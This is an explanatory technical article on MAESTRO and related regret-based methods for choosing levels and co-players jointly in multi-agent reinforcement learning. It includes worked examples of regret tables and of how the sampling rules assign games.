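# Joint curricula over environments and co-players in multi-agent regret-based environment design

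## Background on environment design, regret and training against other agents

Multi-agent environment design trains game-playing agents by automatically choosing the map or track for each game and the agent's opponent or partner. The regret-based form chooses the combinations where the agent in training falls furthest short of the best achievable result. The idea combines two older lines of research, on choosing environments and on choosing opponents, both of which use reinforcement learning.

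In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, written π, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps into the episode multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives these definitions in full.

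A level is one specific version of an environment, such as an arrangement of walls in a maze, a race track or a kitchen layout. Agents tend to overfit to the levels they train on, so researchers generate many levels by algorithm and test the agent on levels it didn't see in training. This raises the question of which levels to train on.

### Choosing levels by regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design (UED) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, called free parameters, such as the positions of the walls. During training, a teacher sets these parameters in response to the results of the learning agent, called the student. The two play a game in which the student looks for a policy with a high return and the teacher looks for levels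 that score well on its own objective.

The simplest teacher is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random regardless of the student's ability. In a maze world, this mostly produces scattered blocks that rarely form a real wall. Minimax training instead chooses the levels where the student's return is lowest. The teacher can easily achieve this by walling off the goal, which minimises the student's return but teaches it nothing, because no policy could have done better.

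Regret removes the cheap solution. The student's regret on a level θ is the value of the best policy for that level minus the value of the student's policy:

regret(π, θ) = max over π* of V^θ(π*) − V^θ(π)

If no policy can reach the goal in a level, the student's return equals the best possible return and the regret is zero. The regret is also zero if the student has mastered the level. A teacher that maximises regret therefore favours levels that some policy can solve but the student cannot yet.

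Regret also affects the order in which the teacher presents levels. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the best policy earns more on an easy level than on a hard one, so among the levels the student fails outright, the easiest has the largest regret. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the teacher will favour the simplest task the student cannot yet do, and move to harder ones as the student improves. The argument depends on the bonus or on discounting, which has the same effect. With a flat, undiscounted reward for success, every solvable level that the student fails would have the same regret.

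The student in this game also has a target, the minimax-regret policy, whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Two examples from the same paper show how minimax regret differs from more familiar rules. In the first, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Choosing by worst outcome alone selects A. But A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so minimax regret selects B. The second example has five levels, and a score of 75 counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five specialists each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Each specialist has a higher average than the steady policy, 80 against 75, but fails on one level. Its largest regret is 100, against 25 for the steady policy, so minimax regret selects the steady policy.

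Dennis and colleagues prove a general version for tasks whose outcomes divide into successes and failures. If the gap between the two classes is wider than the spread within either, and some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. The last assumption is strong, because an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and has limited time may have no such policy.

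The best policy for every level is not known in practice, so practical methods estimate regret. PAIRED, the algorithm in the 2020 paper, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns as the estimate. Its students solved 40% of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth and 18% in a hand-designed maze, neither of which had appeared in training. Students trained with minimax solved 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation solved none in either. These percentages are rough because each comes from five training runs with ten trials per run, but minimax training and domain randomisation clearly did not prepare students for mazes.

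### Replaying levels instead of building them

PAIRED's teacher must learn to construct levels, and it adapts slowly. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, took a different route: generate levels at random and keep track of the useful ones. Each episode of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) starts with a random decision either to play a new level or to replay an old one. After the episode PLR gives the level a score, an estimate of how much the student could still learn there, and records when the student played it. The probability of replaying level i is

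P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

In the first term, Sᵢ is the level's score and h(Sᵢ) is 1 divided by its rank, so only the order of the scores matters. A smaller β concentrates replay on the highest-ranked levels. With three stored levels, β = 1 and ρ = 0, the replay probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. In the second term, c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which level i last came up. A level's score reflects the student as it was in that episode and can become stale, so PLR reserves a share ρ of replay for the levels that have waited longest.

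PLR originally scored levels by the average size of the error in the student's predictions of its own return, not by regret. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that these errors are largest on levels at the limit of the student's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On a level the student cannot solve, it fails consistently, which is easy to predict. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in ten of them.

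A year later, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, analysed PLR as a form of UED with two teachers. One curates the stored levels, and maximises regret when levels are scored by estimated regret instead of prediction error. The other supplies random levels. Training on these as well can pull the student towards policies that excel on unstructured levels but are less robust elsewhere. The paper shows that at a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can gain by changing its strategy alone, the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best attainable. Here returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and p is the curator's share of the training. This bound is loose unless p is close to 1. For returns between 0 and 1 and p = ½, it equals 1, which is the largest gap possible.

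Robust PLR, the variant that came out of this analysis, closes the gap by training on less data. The student still plays random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it learns only from replayed levels. At equilibrium the student's policy is then a minimax-regret policy, although the proof does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. In the 2021 experiments, Robust PLR transferred better than plain PLR to human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the replay formula to select levels from its own buffer.

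### Games with free parameters and several agents

In all of this work, the challenge comes only from the level. When a second agent shares the level, the difficulty also depends on what that agent does. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first algorithm to choose levels and opponents jointly by regret, formalizes this case as an underspecified partially observable stochastic game.

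An underspecified partially observable stochastic game has n agents and a set of states. The current state and the actions of all the agents together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. The game is partially observable because each agent receives an individual observation that may leave out much of the state. It is underspecified because its rules have free parameters, and fixing them at θ produces one level. With n = 1, the definition reduces to the single-agent setting of UED. The definition covers cooperative, competitive and mixed games, though Samvelyan and colleagues studied only two-player competitive games.

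The student's objective in such a game is

min over π of max over (θ, π′) of [ V^θ(π*, π′) − V^θ(π, π′) ]

where π′ is the policy of the co-player, meaning any other agent in the level, and V^θ is the value that the student's side obtains on level θ. The policy π* is the best response: the one that earns the most on that level with that co-player, so it can differ from pair to pair. For each pair of level and co-player, the expression in brackets subtracts what the student earns from what the best response earns. The maximum finds the pair with the largest shortfall. The student should choose the policy that makes this largest shortfall as small as possible, and so has to be ready for every co-player on every level.

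The advantages of using regret to select levels also apply to selecting opponents. If every policy loses to an opponent by the same margin on some level, the student's regret for that level and opponent is zero, so the teacher has no reason to select the pair. A weak opponent can produce high regret if it makes mistakes that a best response would exploit but the student does not.

### Choosing opponents

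Methods for choosing co-players were developed mostly for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The simplest is self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself, so its opponent always matches it in strength, even as it improves. Self-play combined with search led to superhuman programs for backgammon, chess and Go.

Self-play can fail when strategies cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the AlphaStar paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the typical case, in which A defeats B, B defeats C, and A loses to C. An agent that trains only against its current self can cycle through such strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat ones it used to beat.

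Fictitious play, a model of learning from 1951, deals with cycles by having each player choose a best response to the average of its opponent's behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium (reviewed in Heinrich and Silver, 2016, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*). *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) turned the model into a learning algorithm for games with many moves. Each agent uses reinforcement learning on a record of its games against others to learn an approximate best response, and supervised learning on a record of its own actions to model its average strategy. Heinrich and Silver (2016) brought a neural-network version close to equilibrium in Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research, while common reinforcement learning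 methods diverged. Later work often uses a simpler form, which stores frozen copies of the student's past policies and draws an opponent from them uniformly.

Uniform drawing wastes games. Late in training many of the stored policies are far weaker than the student, and beating them again teaches it little. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which student A meets stored opponent B with probability

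P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The function f sets the curriculum. One choice, f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the opponents that beat the student most often, and a larger p sharpens the preference. Another, f_var(x) = x(1 − x), favours evenly matched ones. The table works this out for a student with three stored opponents.

| Student's win rate against the opponent | Uniform draw | f_hard with p = 1 | f_var |
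|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues compared the schemes in a reduced experiment with one map and one match-up. Self-play reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,519, compared with 1,273 for prioritised fictitious self-play and 1,143 for the uniform version. But self-play also forgot much more. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with roughly 70% for the other two. An even mixture of self-play and the prioritised scheme did slightly better than either on both measures.

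Win rate is also a cruder signal than regret. Under f_hard, the student plays most often against opponents it cannot beat, even if no policy could beat them. Minimax level design has the same weakness. The risk is small when the opponents are past copies of the student and the map is fair, but it grows if the level favours one side.

A more general scheme came from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their concern was overfitting to other agents: policies that learn side by side adapt to each other and then do badly with anyone else. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds up a population of policies for each player, starting from a single random one. In each round it

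- estimates by simulation the payoff of every combination of stored policies;
- computes from these payoffs a meta-strategy, which assigns a probability to each stored policy;
- trains a new policy as an approximate best response to opponents drawn with those probabilities, and adds it to the population.

The opponents stay fixed while the new policy trains, so its learning problem is stationary. Several older methods are special cases of PSRO. If the meta-strategy puts all its weight on the newest stored policy, PSRO becomes iterated best response. Equal weights on all stored policies give fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table give the double oracle algorithm, a method for solving large games. Lanctot and colleagues warned that responses to an exact equilibrium can overfit to it and fail in parts of the game that it never reaches, so they gave every stored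 policy a minimum probability. PSRO takes a lot of computation, since each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch and the payoff table for K policies and n players has Kⁿ entries.

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines a player's regret as the payoff of its best response to the others' strategies minus its current payoff. The student's objective over pairs uses the same difference, but here the level is fixed. PSRO researchers mainly use regret to monitor how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium.

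Before 2022, one line of work adapted levels to a student that faced no other learning agent, while the other adapted co-players but not levels. Some multi-agent projects varied their levels at random, without regard to the student or its opponent; Samvelyan and colleagues cite hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag as examples. The 2021 XLand project had a curriculum over both environments and tasks for agents in shared worlds, but selected them with hand-written heuristics and rejection sampling. None of these projects used regret to choose a level and a co-player together for the student.

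## How levels and co-players interact

In competitive games, a level that is hard against one opponent is not always hard against another. Samvelyan and colleagues give the example of an empty arena, which may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding hallways may be hard against a defensive one. The easiest way to combine the two lines of research would be to run separate curricula for levels and opponents, each of which could rank its options by the student's average regret, but this works only if the same levels are hard against every opponent.

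### A worked example

To show what can go wrong, Samvelyan and colleagues made up a small game with four levels and three co-players. The table shows the student's regret for each pair of level and co-player, with averages in the margins.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Co-player B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
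| Co-player C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A teacher that ranks levels by the averages in the bottom row picks level 3, and one that ranks co-players by the averages in the right-hand column picks C. That pair has regret 0.4, but level 1 with co-player A has regret 0.6. A teacher can't identify this better pair from the averages, because level 1 and A each tie for the lowest average in their group.

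Choosing the co-player and level one after the other doesn't help if the first choice is still based on average regret. A teacher that starts with co-player C finds no level with regret above 0.4, and one that starts with level 3 gets a regret of 0.4 with every co-player. MAESTRO instead ranks each co-player by the highest regret among the levels stored for it. In this example, it chooses co-player A and then level 1.

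A curriculum usually spreads training over several pairs, and choosing levels and co-players separately then causes a different kind of loss. Suppose the teacher wants to split the games evenly between the two hardest pairs, level 1 with A and level 2 with B, which have an average regret of 0.55. If it draws the level and the co-player independently, it can still use each of these levels and each of these co-players in half of the games. But half of the games will then pair level 1 with B or level 2 with A, where the regret is only 0.1. The average regret falls to 0.325, slightly less than the 0.333 from drawing pairs at random from the whole table.

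### When separate choice is safe

Separate choice always finds the best pair if regret is the sum of a level term and a co-player term:

regret(θ, π′) = a(θ) + b(π′)

Averaging over co-players turns b into a constant, so the level with the highest average is the one with the highest a. Likewise, the co-player with the highest average has the highest b. No pair has a larger sum than this level and co-player.

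A pair's interaction is its actual regret minus the regret this additive pattern predicts, which is the level's average plus the co-player's average minus the overall average. For level 1 with co-player A, the prediction is 0.30 + 0.325 − 0.333, or about 0.29. The actual regret is 0.6, so the interaction is about 0.31, more than half of the entry. For level 2 with A, the prediction is 0.325 and the actual regret is 0.1, so the interaction is about −0.23. Over the whole table, interactions account for 92% of the variance, differences between levels for 7.5%, and differences between co-players for less than 1%. Samvelyan and colleagues built the table to make a point, so these percentages don't show how large interactions are in real games.

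The additive condition is stricter than necessary. If one level has the highest regret against every co-player, and one co-player has the highest regret on every level, choosing each by its average regret finds a pair with the highest regret. This can happen even when regret is far from additive, for example when it is a positive level factor multiplied by a positive co-player factor. Separate choice can fail only if the ranking of levels changes with the co-player, or the ranking of co-players changes with the level. In the table, level 1 is the hardest of the four levels against A and the easiest against B and C.

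There is also a general reason to doubt that regret is additive while a student is still learning. A student that plays perfectly against an attacker in an open arena and against a defender in a maze has zero regret on both pairs. If regret is additive, the student's regrets on the swapped pairs, the attacker in the maze and the defender in the arena, must also sum to zero. Since regret is never negative, the student would have to play both of those pairs perfectly too. An additive table therefore cannot represent a student that has mastered some combinations but not others made from the same parts.

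### LaserTag and MultiCarRacing

Samvelyan and colleagues looked for interactions in two games. The first, LaserTag, comes from Lanctot and colleagues, whose experiments suggested that the effect of an unfamiliar co-player depends on the map. In Lanctot and colleagues' version, an agent hit twice by the other's light beam returns to a starting point, the shooter scores a point, and play continues for 1,000 steps. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs and then exchanged partners between runs. On the smallest of three maps, the exchanged pairs scored 34% fewer points than the pairs that had trained together. On the other two, where the agents saw less of the map at a time, the losses were 63% and 72%. In an apple-gathering game that requires little reaction to the other player, the loss was only 0.3%. These figures add up both agents' points and involve no best response, so they do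 not measure regret, but they show that the loss from playing with an unfamiliar co-player can double from one map to another.

Samvelyan and colleagues' version of LaserTag is a shorter game that ends at the first tag. The shooter gets 1 point and the other agent gets −1, or both get 0 if time runs out. Each agent sees the 5×5 cells in front of it and can turn left or right, move forward, shoot or do nothing. A generator samples the side length of the square grid (5 to 15 cells) and the share of walls (0% to 50%), then places the walls and the two agents at random. In some levels, the agents cannot reach each other.

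In MultiCarRacing, two cars race over one lap of a track made of n tiles. The first car to reach a tile gets 1,000/n points and the second gets 500/n, while each car loses 0.1 points per time step. The race ends when at least one car has reached every tile, counting both cars' tiles together, or when a car leaves the map. Each agent sees a top-down image centred on its own car and controls the car's steering, acceleration and braking. The cars can push and block each other. For training, a generator builds each track as a closed curve from 12 random control points.

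LaserTag is a zero-sum game, but MultiCarRacing's scoring makes it only approximately zero-sum. The two cars earn a total of 1,500/n points for a tile they both reach and 1,000/n for a tile only one of them reaches. Two cars that force each other off the road can both lose points.

### The measured regret landscapes

At the end of training, Samvelyan and colleagues took 16 random levels from each game and estimated a MAESTRO student's regret on each level against every co-player in its population. They call these estimates a regret landscape. In both games, estimated regret depended on both the level and the co-player. As in the small table above, the level with the highest average regret and the co-player with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret.

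So the problem in the invented table does occur in trained agents, though its size is harder to judge. The argument relies on the position of the maximum and does not divide the variation into level, co-player and interaction effects. Each entry is also an estimate, and estimation errors look exactly like interactions. Even if true regret were additive, one overestimated entry could exceed the entry for the pair that the averages pick out. Independent repeat estimates for every pair would let researchers separate errors from interactions. The landscapes also describe students that had already completed a joint curriculum, and interactions could be stronger or weaker earlier in training.

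Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six methods, which combine two ways of choosing levels with three ways of choosing opponents. Samvelyan points out in the thesis version that all six choose levels and co-players independently. This matters when a level's difficulty depends on the opponent. With Prioritized Level Replay, for instance, these methods keep a single store of levels and score each level based on the opponent the student last met there. A level that is hard against only one opponent can therefore drop in the ranking after a game against another. MAESTRO stores levels separately for each co-player, and its students outscored those of all six methods in tournaments.

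### How the curricula change during training

Samvelyan and colleagues also tracked the average properties of the levels used in training. In LaserTag, the share of walls rose during MAESTRO's training, while the grids first grew and then shrank, becoming smaller than those used by the other methods. Wall density also rose in methods that used Prioritized Level Replay, but their grids did not shrink as much.

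MAESTRO can only select from the levels the generator produces, and it shifted the mix by a fairly small amount, a few percentage points of wall and a cell or two of grid size. In the copy of the paper on Meta's research site, *Maestro Open Ended Environment Design for Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the plot axes run from 24% to 34% for walls and from 9 to 12 cells for the side of the grid. The generator's random levels should average 25% walls and 10 cells.

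In MultiCarRacing, MAESTRO and the replay-based methods all favoured tracks with a large enclosed area and many notches, places where the outline bends inwards. The differences in notches were slight, as the axis runs only from 0.485 to 0.505. Under MAESTRO, amplitude, a measure of how strongly the track winds, changed more clearly, falling gradually on an axis that runs from 0.10 to 0.18. Samvelyan and colleagues still describe the tracks as increasingly challenging, with many sharp turns.

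Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the change in LaserTag grids to better opponents. Early on, the difficulty is finding a way through the maze, which is harder on larger grids. Once stronger agents have entered the population, larger mazes give lower regret. On a small grid with many walls, the student still has to navigate, but it also meets a capable opponent sooner and more often. The researchers suggest a similar reason for the race tracks, where gentler bends may leave more stretches on which the cars can compete without losing points overall.

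Part of this explanation follows from how MAESTRO works. The generator draws all grid sizes with equal probability throughout training, and MAESTRO keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. If the selected grids become smaller, the estimated regret of small grids must have risen relative to that of large ones. But this could have happened without better opponents, because the student's regret on large mazes may fall against any opponent once it has learned to search them.

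Better opponents can't fully explain why the grids shrink, because in the replay-based method that uses self-play, the opponent improves together with the student, yet the grids shrink less. The accuracy of the regret scores may also matter. Under self-play, the opponent keeps changing after the student has played a level, so the stored regret estimate goes out of date, whereas MAESTRO's stored co-players stay fixed. A more direct test would compare one frozen student's regret on small and large grids, first against early co-players and then against late ones.

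### The loop between levels and co-players

Although the cause of the shrinking grids is uncertain, the design of MAESTRO clearly connects the two curricula in both directions.

The levels selected in one period help determine how strong the next opponents are and what they are good at, because MAESTRO trains a single student and periodically adds a frozen copy of it to the population of co-players. In LaserTag, a copy from early in training has had little practice at searching a maze or aiming, while a later copy has trained among dense walls.

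A level's score depends on the co-player. When the generator produces a new level, the student plays it against one co-player, and MAESTRO stores the result with that co-player. The same level might get a low score with an early copy of the student, which the current student beats easily, and a high score with a later copy that waits around a corner. Adding a co-player to the population can therefore change which levels are worth storing, even though the generator stays the same.

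The stored levels also influence which existing co-player the student meets next. In the invented table, suppose training on level 1 with A reduces the regret on that pair from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The highest regret is then 0.5, for level 2 with B, so a joint teacher changes both the level and the co-player. A teacher that uses separate averages would choose level 3 with C, as before. An old co-player can also return to the top of the ranking if the generator produces a level on which the student plays badly with it.

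This loop doesn't guarantee a useful training sequence. All co-players come from one student, so the population will lack any tactic that the student never learned on any level. How the curriculum changes also depends on the game. In LaserTag, the loop made the agents meet more often. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) extends the pairing of levels and co-players to cooperation with people. In cooperative cooking games, a joint curriculum can drift towards kitchens that are already easy.

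### XLand's hand-made filters

Two years before MAESTRO, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment for games with up to three players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the co-players, and all three varied during training.

Their example of this interaction is a game in which two players each score by holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If both spheres are in plain view, the agent does best by going to the nearer one. If the co-player quickly takes the purple sphere away, it may be better to go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, which removes the agent from the world for three seconds, the agent should hide or tag first. Changing the world can also turn the game into a memory problem, when obstacles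 block the path to a sphere, or a building problem, when the only visible sphere is on a higher floor.

XLand selects training tasks by filtering random proposals. For each proposed task, the system plays ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if

- the agent rarely gets a high score;
- the agent very probably does better than the random policy by some margin;
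- the random policy does not itself do well.

The first condition removes tasks that are too easy, and the second removes those that are too hard. The system tests the whole combination of world, goals and co-players, so it can reject a level with one co-player that would be suitable with another. This makes its curriculum joint in the same sense as MAESTRO's, though the two systems use different standards for accepting a task.

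Suppose a best response could score 800 on a task where the agent and the random policy both score 0. The agent's regret is 800, close to the maximum on XLand's scale of 0 to 900. A regret-based teacher would give this task high priority, while XLand would reject it as too hard. Now suppose the agent always scores 400 on another task, where the best possible score is 410 and the random policy scores almost nothing. The regret is only 10, but XLand would still accept the task if its cut-off for a high score were 450, one of the illustrative values Stooke and colleagues give.

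One argument for XLand's approach is that an agent that never scores gets little guidance from trial and error, even if a better policy could score highly. XLand's filters also don't need an estimate of the best possible score, which regret-based methods have to approximate. But the filters need suitable cut-offs, which change as the agent learns.

XLand adjusts the cut-offs by population-based training. Several agents train at once, each with its own cut-offs, and the system periodically compares them on validation tasks at several percentiles of their scores. If one agent is at least as good as another at every percentile and better at one or more, a copy of it replaces the weaker agent. The copy keeps the stronger agent's network, current training tasks and cut-offs, with some random changes to the cut-offs. MAESTRO does not use this procedure, which Samvelyan and colleagues say requires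 a lot of computation.

The pool of co-players began with one policy that did nothing and one that acted at random, and each generation of training added its best agent. From the third of five generations onwards, the average strength of the co-players in the accepted tasks rose during training. The games also became more competitive, and their goals offered fewer alternative ways to score. Stooke and colleagues had not built in a preference for any of these properties. They attribute the changes to the filters' response to the agent's performance, though adding a stronger agent in every generation could also have contributed to the rise in co-player strength.

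The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 held-out test tasks, each a combination of a world, a game and co-players. In a separate comparison early in training, agents trained without the filters scored on significantly fewer tasks than agents trained with the full method, which scored on 84%. This supports choosing tasks in response to the agent, but the experiment didn't compare choosing environments and co-players jointly with choosing them separately, or the filters with regret.

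### Instructions and levels as a parallel case

A similar problem arises when a curriculum pairs levels with instructions instead of co-players. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) introduced ATLAS, which uses regret to select an instruction and a level together for a single agent. The levels are grids of rooms containing keys, doors, balls and coloured squares. An instruction can have several steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square.

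A level without doors and an instruction to open a red door may each be good on their own, but together they are impossible to solve. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost none of the problems in a large random sample. Agents trained with Robust PLR, or with ACCEL, which also makes small edits to stored problems, did far better. The share of solvable pairs among the problems these two methods stored rose towards 100%.

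The researchers then limited each instruction to objects present in its level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Training on random pairs now worked about as well as the regret-based methods, with a success rate of around 92% on hand-designed problems. The regret-based methods improved by only 1% to 3%. Selecting pairs by regret had therefore helped mainly by removing unsolvable pairs.

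Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested ACCEL without level edits and without instruction edits. Performance fell significantly in both cases. This is evidence for varying both parts, but the restricted versions still scored instructions and levels as pairs. None of the experiments compared ATLAS with two separate regret-based curricula, so they don't show how much performance would be lost by choosing levels and instructions separately.

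The parallel with co-players also has a limit. If walls completely separate the two agents in a LaserTag level, the level is useless against any opponent, so a curriculum over levels alone can discard it. But an instruction that is impossible in one level may be useful in others, and that level may be useful with other instructions, so a curriculum has to evaluate the two together to detect the problem.

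## The MAESTRO algorithm step by step

Samvelyan and colleagues built MAESTRO from two existing methods. It finds and replays levels as in Robust PLR, and it stores past policies to use as opponents, as in fictitious self-play. MAESTRO links the two by favouring the co-player whose stored levels include the highest estimated regret.

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning. In their 2022 workshop version, Samvelyan and colleagues expanded it as Multi-Agent Environment-Space Response Oracles, a name similar to the policy-space response oracles (PSRO) of Lanctot and colleagues. An unrelated method by Boyuan Wu (2025), *MAESTRO: Multi-Agent Environment Shaping through Task and Reward Optimization*, uses a large language model to write traffic scenarios and reward functions for training cooperating traffic signals.

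### One training cycle

MAESTRO needs a generator of random levels, a student and a population of co-players. Each co-player has its own level buffer, a limited store of high-scoring levels. Every episode follows the same steps:

1. MAESTRO draws a co-player, usually the one with the highest regret score in its buffer.
2. It decides at random whether to replay a stored level, with probability p, or to try a new one.
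3. In a replay, the student plays a level from that co-player's buffer against that co-player, and learns from the episode.
4. Otherwise, the student plays a new random level against the co-player, but does not learn from the episode.
5. MAESTRO estimates the student's regret from the episode and updates the co-player's buffer.

After many episodes, MAESTRO copies the student, freezes the copy's network weights and adds the copy to the population with an empty buffer. The student continues learning.

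Step 5 treats new and replayed levels differently. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the new level replaces the lowest-scoring one, but only if its own score is higher. A replayed level is already in the buffer, so its new score replaces the old one. As the student masters a level, its score falls, and it is eventually replaced by a harder one. The update doesn't change other co-players' buffers, even if they contain the same level.

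In MAESTRO, the student plays new levels only to find ones to train on later. If p is 0.5, half of its episodes are not used for training. MAESTRO takes this step from Robust PLR, whose minimax-regret result depends on not training on new levels.

The cycle would work with any score for a pair. In the thesis version, Samvelyan considers accumulated reward and learning progress as alternatives, but prefers regret because it protects the student against very poor worst-case results. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* keeps the cycle and the separate buffers for a cooperative cooking game, but prioritizes pairs with a low return.

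### Choosing the co-player

The rule for finding the preferred co-player is

top co-player = arg max over π′ in 𝔅 of [ max over θ in Λ(π′) of R̃(θ, π′) ]

where 𝔅 is the population, Λ(π′) is the buffer of co-player π′, and R̃ is the estimated regret stored for a pair. The inner maximum finds the highest score in each buffer. The outer one picks the co-player whose buffer has the highest of these scores.

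If MAESTRO always used the top co-player, the student could forget how to play against the others. A new copy would also never get a game, because its empty buffer has no score. MAESTRO therefore gives each of the N co-players a minimum probability of λ/N, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The top co-player gets everything that remains:

P(top) = 1 − (N − 1)λ/N = (N − λ(N − 1))/N

With N = 5 and λ = 0.1, the minimum share is 0.1/5 = 0.02. The four other co-players together get 0.08, leaving 0.92 for the top one. With ten co-players, the top one gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The top co-player's share stays above 1 − λ, which is 0.9 here, however large the population grows.

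The rule doesn't depend on how far the highest score exceeds the others. Suppose the highest scores in five co-players' buffers are 0.60, 0.58, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. The first co-player gets 92% of the games and the second only 2%, although their scores are almost equal. If training then lowers the first buffer's highest score to 0.55, the second co-player gets 92% and the first 2%. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which weights every opponent by the student's win rate, would give similar shares to two opponents with similar win rates.

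Even after drawing the top co-player, MAESTRO may not train the student on the pair with the highest regret, because it then draws a level from the buffer using PLR's replay formula. The chance of drawing the top level depends on β, which controls how strongly the draw favours high ranks, and ρ, the share of replay that depends on waiting time.

Samvelyan and colleagues list β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3 for PLR in LaserTag. If MAESTRO's buffers use the same values, the top-ranked level in a full buffer gets about 87% of the draws by rank, and so about 61% of all replays from that buffer. With five co-players, the highest-scoring pair would account for more than half of the student's training episodes until its score changed. For MultiCarRacing they list β = 1 and ρ = 0.7, which would reduce the pair's share to less than 4% and spread training over hundreds of levels.

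### Separate buffers and frozen weights

Keeping a separate buffer for each co-player lets MAESTRO record that a maze is hard against one and easy against another, which is impossible in a shared buffer with one score per level.

Freezing the co-player's weights keeps each score tied to the same opponent. Suppose that under self-play a level gets a score of 0.7 because the opponent waits behind a wall near the student's starting point. A thousand updates later, the opponent may no longer wait there, and the score would then be based on behavior the student can no longer face. A frozen co-player would still wait there when the student returned to the level.

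Scores can still become outdated because the student keeps learning, a problem that Jiang and colleagues addressed with the ρ term in PLR. In MAESTRO, scores can go much longer between updates. With five co-players and λ = 0.1, each co-player other than the top one gets 2% of the games. If half of those are replays, updating 1,000 stored scores once each for one such co-player takes at least 100,000 games in total.

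An outdated score can persist if it is too low, but one that is too high may push its co-player to the top, in which case the student will soon replay the level and correct the score. For example, the student may have forgotten how to beat an early co-player that it once beat easily. All the scores in that co-player's buffer are low, so the student plays against it again only because of the minimum probability. A larger λ would reveal the problem sooner, but the student would also play more games against co-players it can still beat.

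### Special cases

MAESTRO reduces to simpler methods when the level or the co-player is fixed. If there is only one level, each buffer holds at most that level, and MAESTRO favours the co-player with the highest regret on it. Samvelyan and colleagues describe this as a variant of prioritised fictitious self-play that uses regret instead of the probability of winning.

Choosing opponents by win rate and by regret can lead to quite different choices. Suppose the earlier student, which beats three stored opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games, faces opponents that a best response would beat in 100%, 100% and 10%. The student's regret, measured in win rate, is then 10, 50 and 0 percentage points. With p = 1, the win-rate rule f_hard puts 60% of the games against the third opponent, although no policy could do better against it. With λ = 0.1, MAESTRO puts 93% of the games against the second opponent,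 where the student has most to gain, and a little over 3% against each of the others.

If the population instead consists of one frozen co-player, step 1 has no choice to make and λ has no effect. The co-player's behaviour becomes a fixed part of the environment, like the movement of an obstacle. MAESTRO then reduces to PLR with a single buffer. This is the robust form of PLR because the student still learns only from replays.

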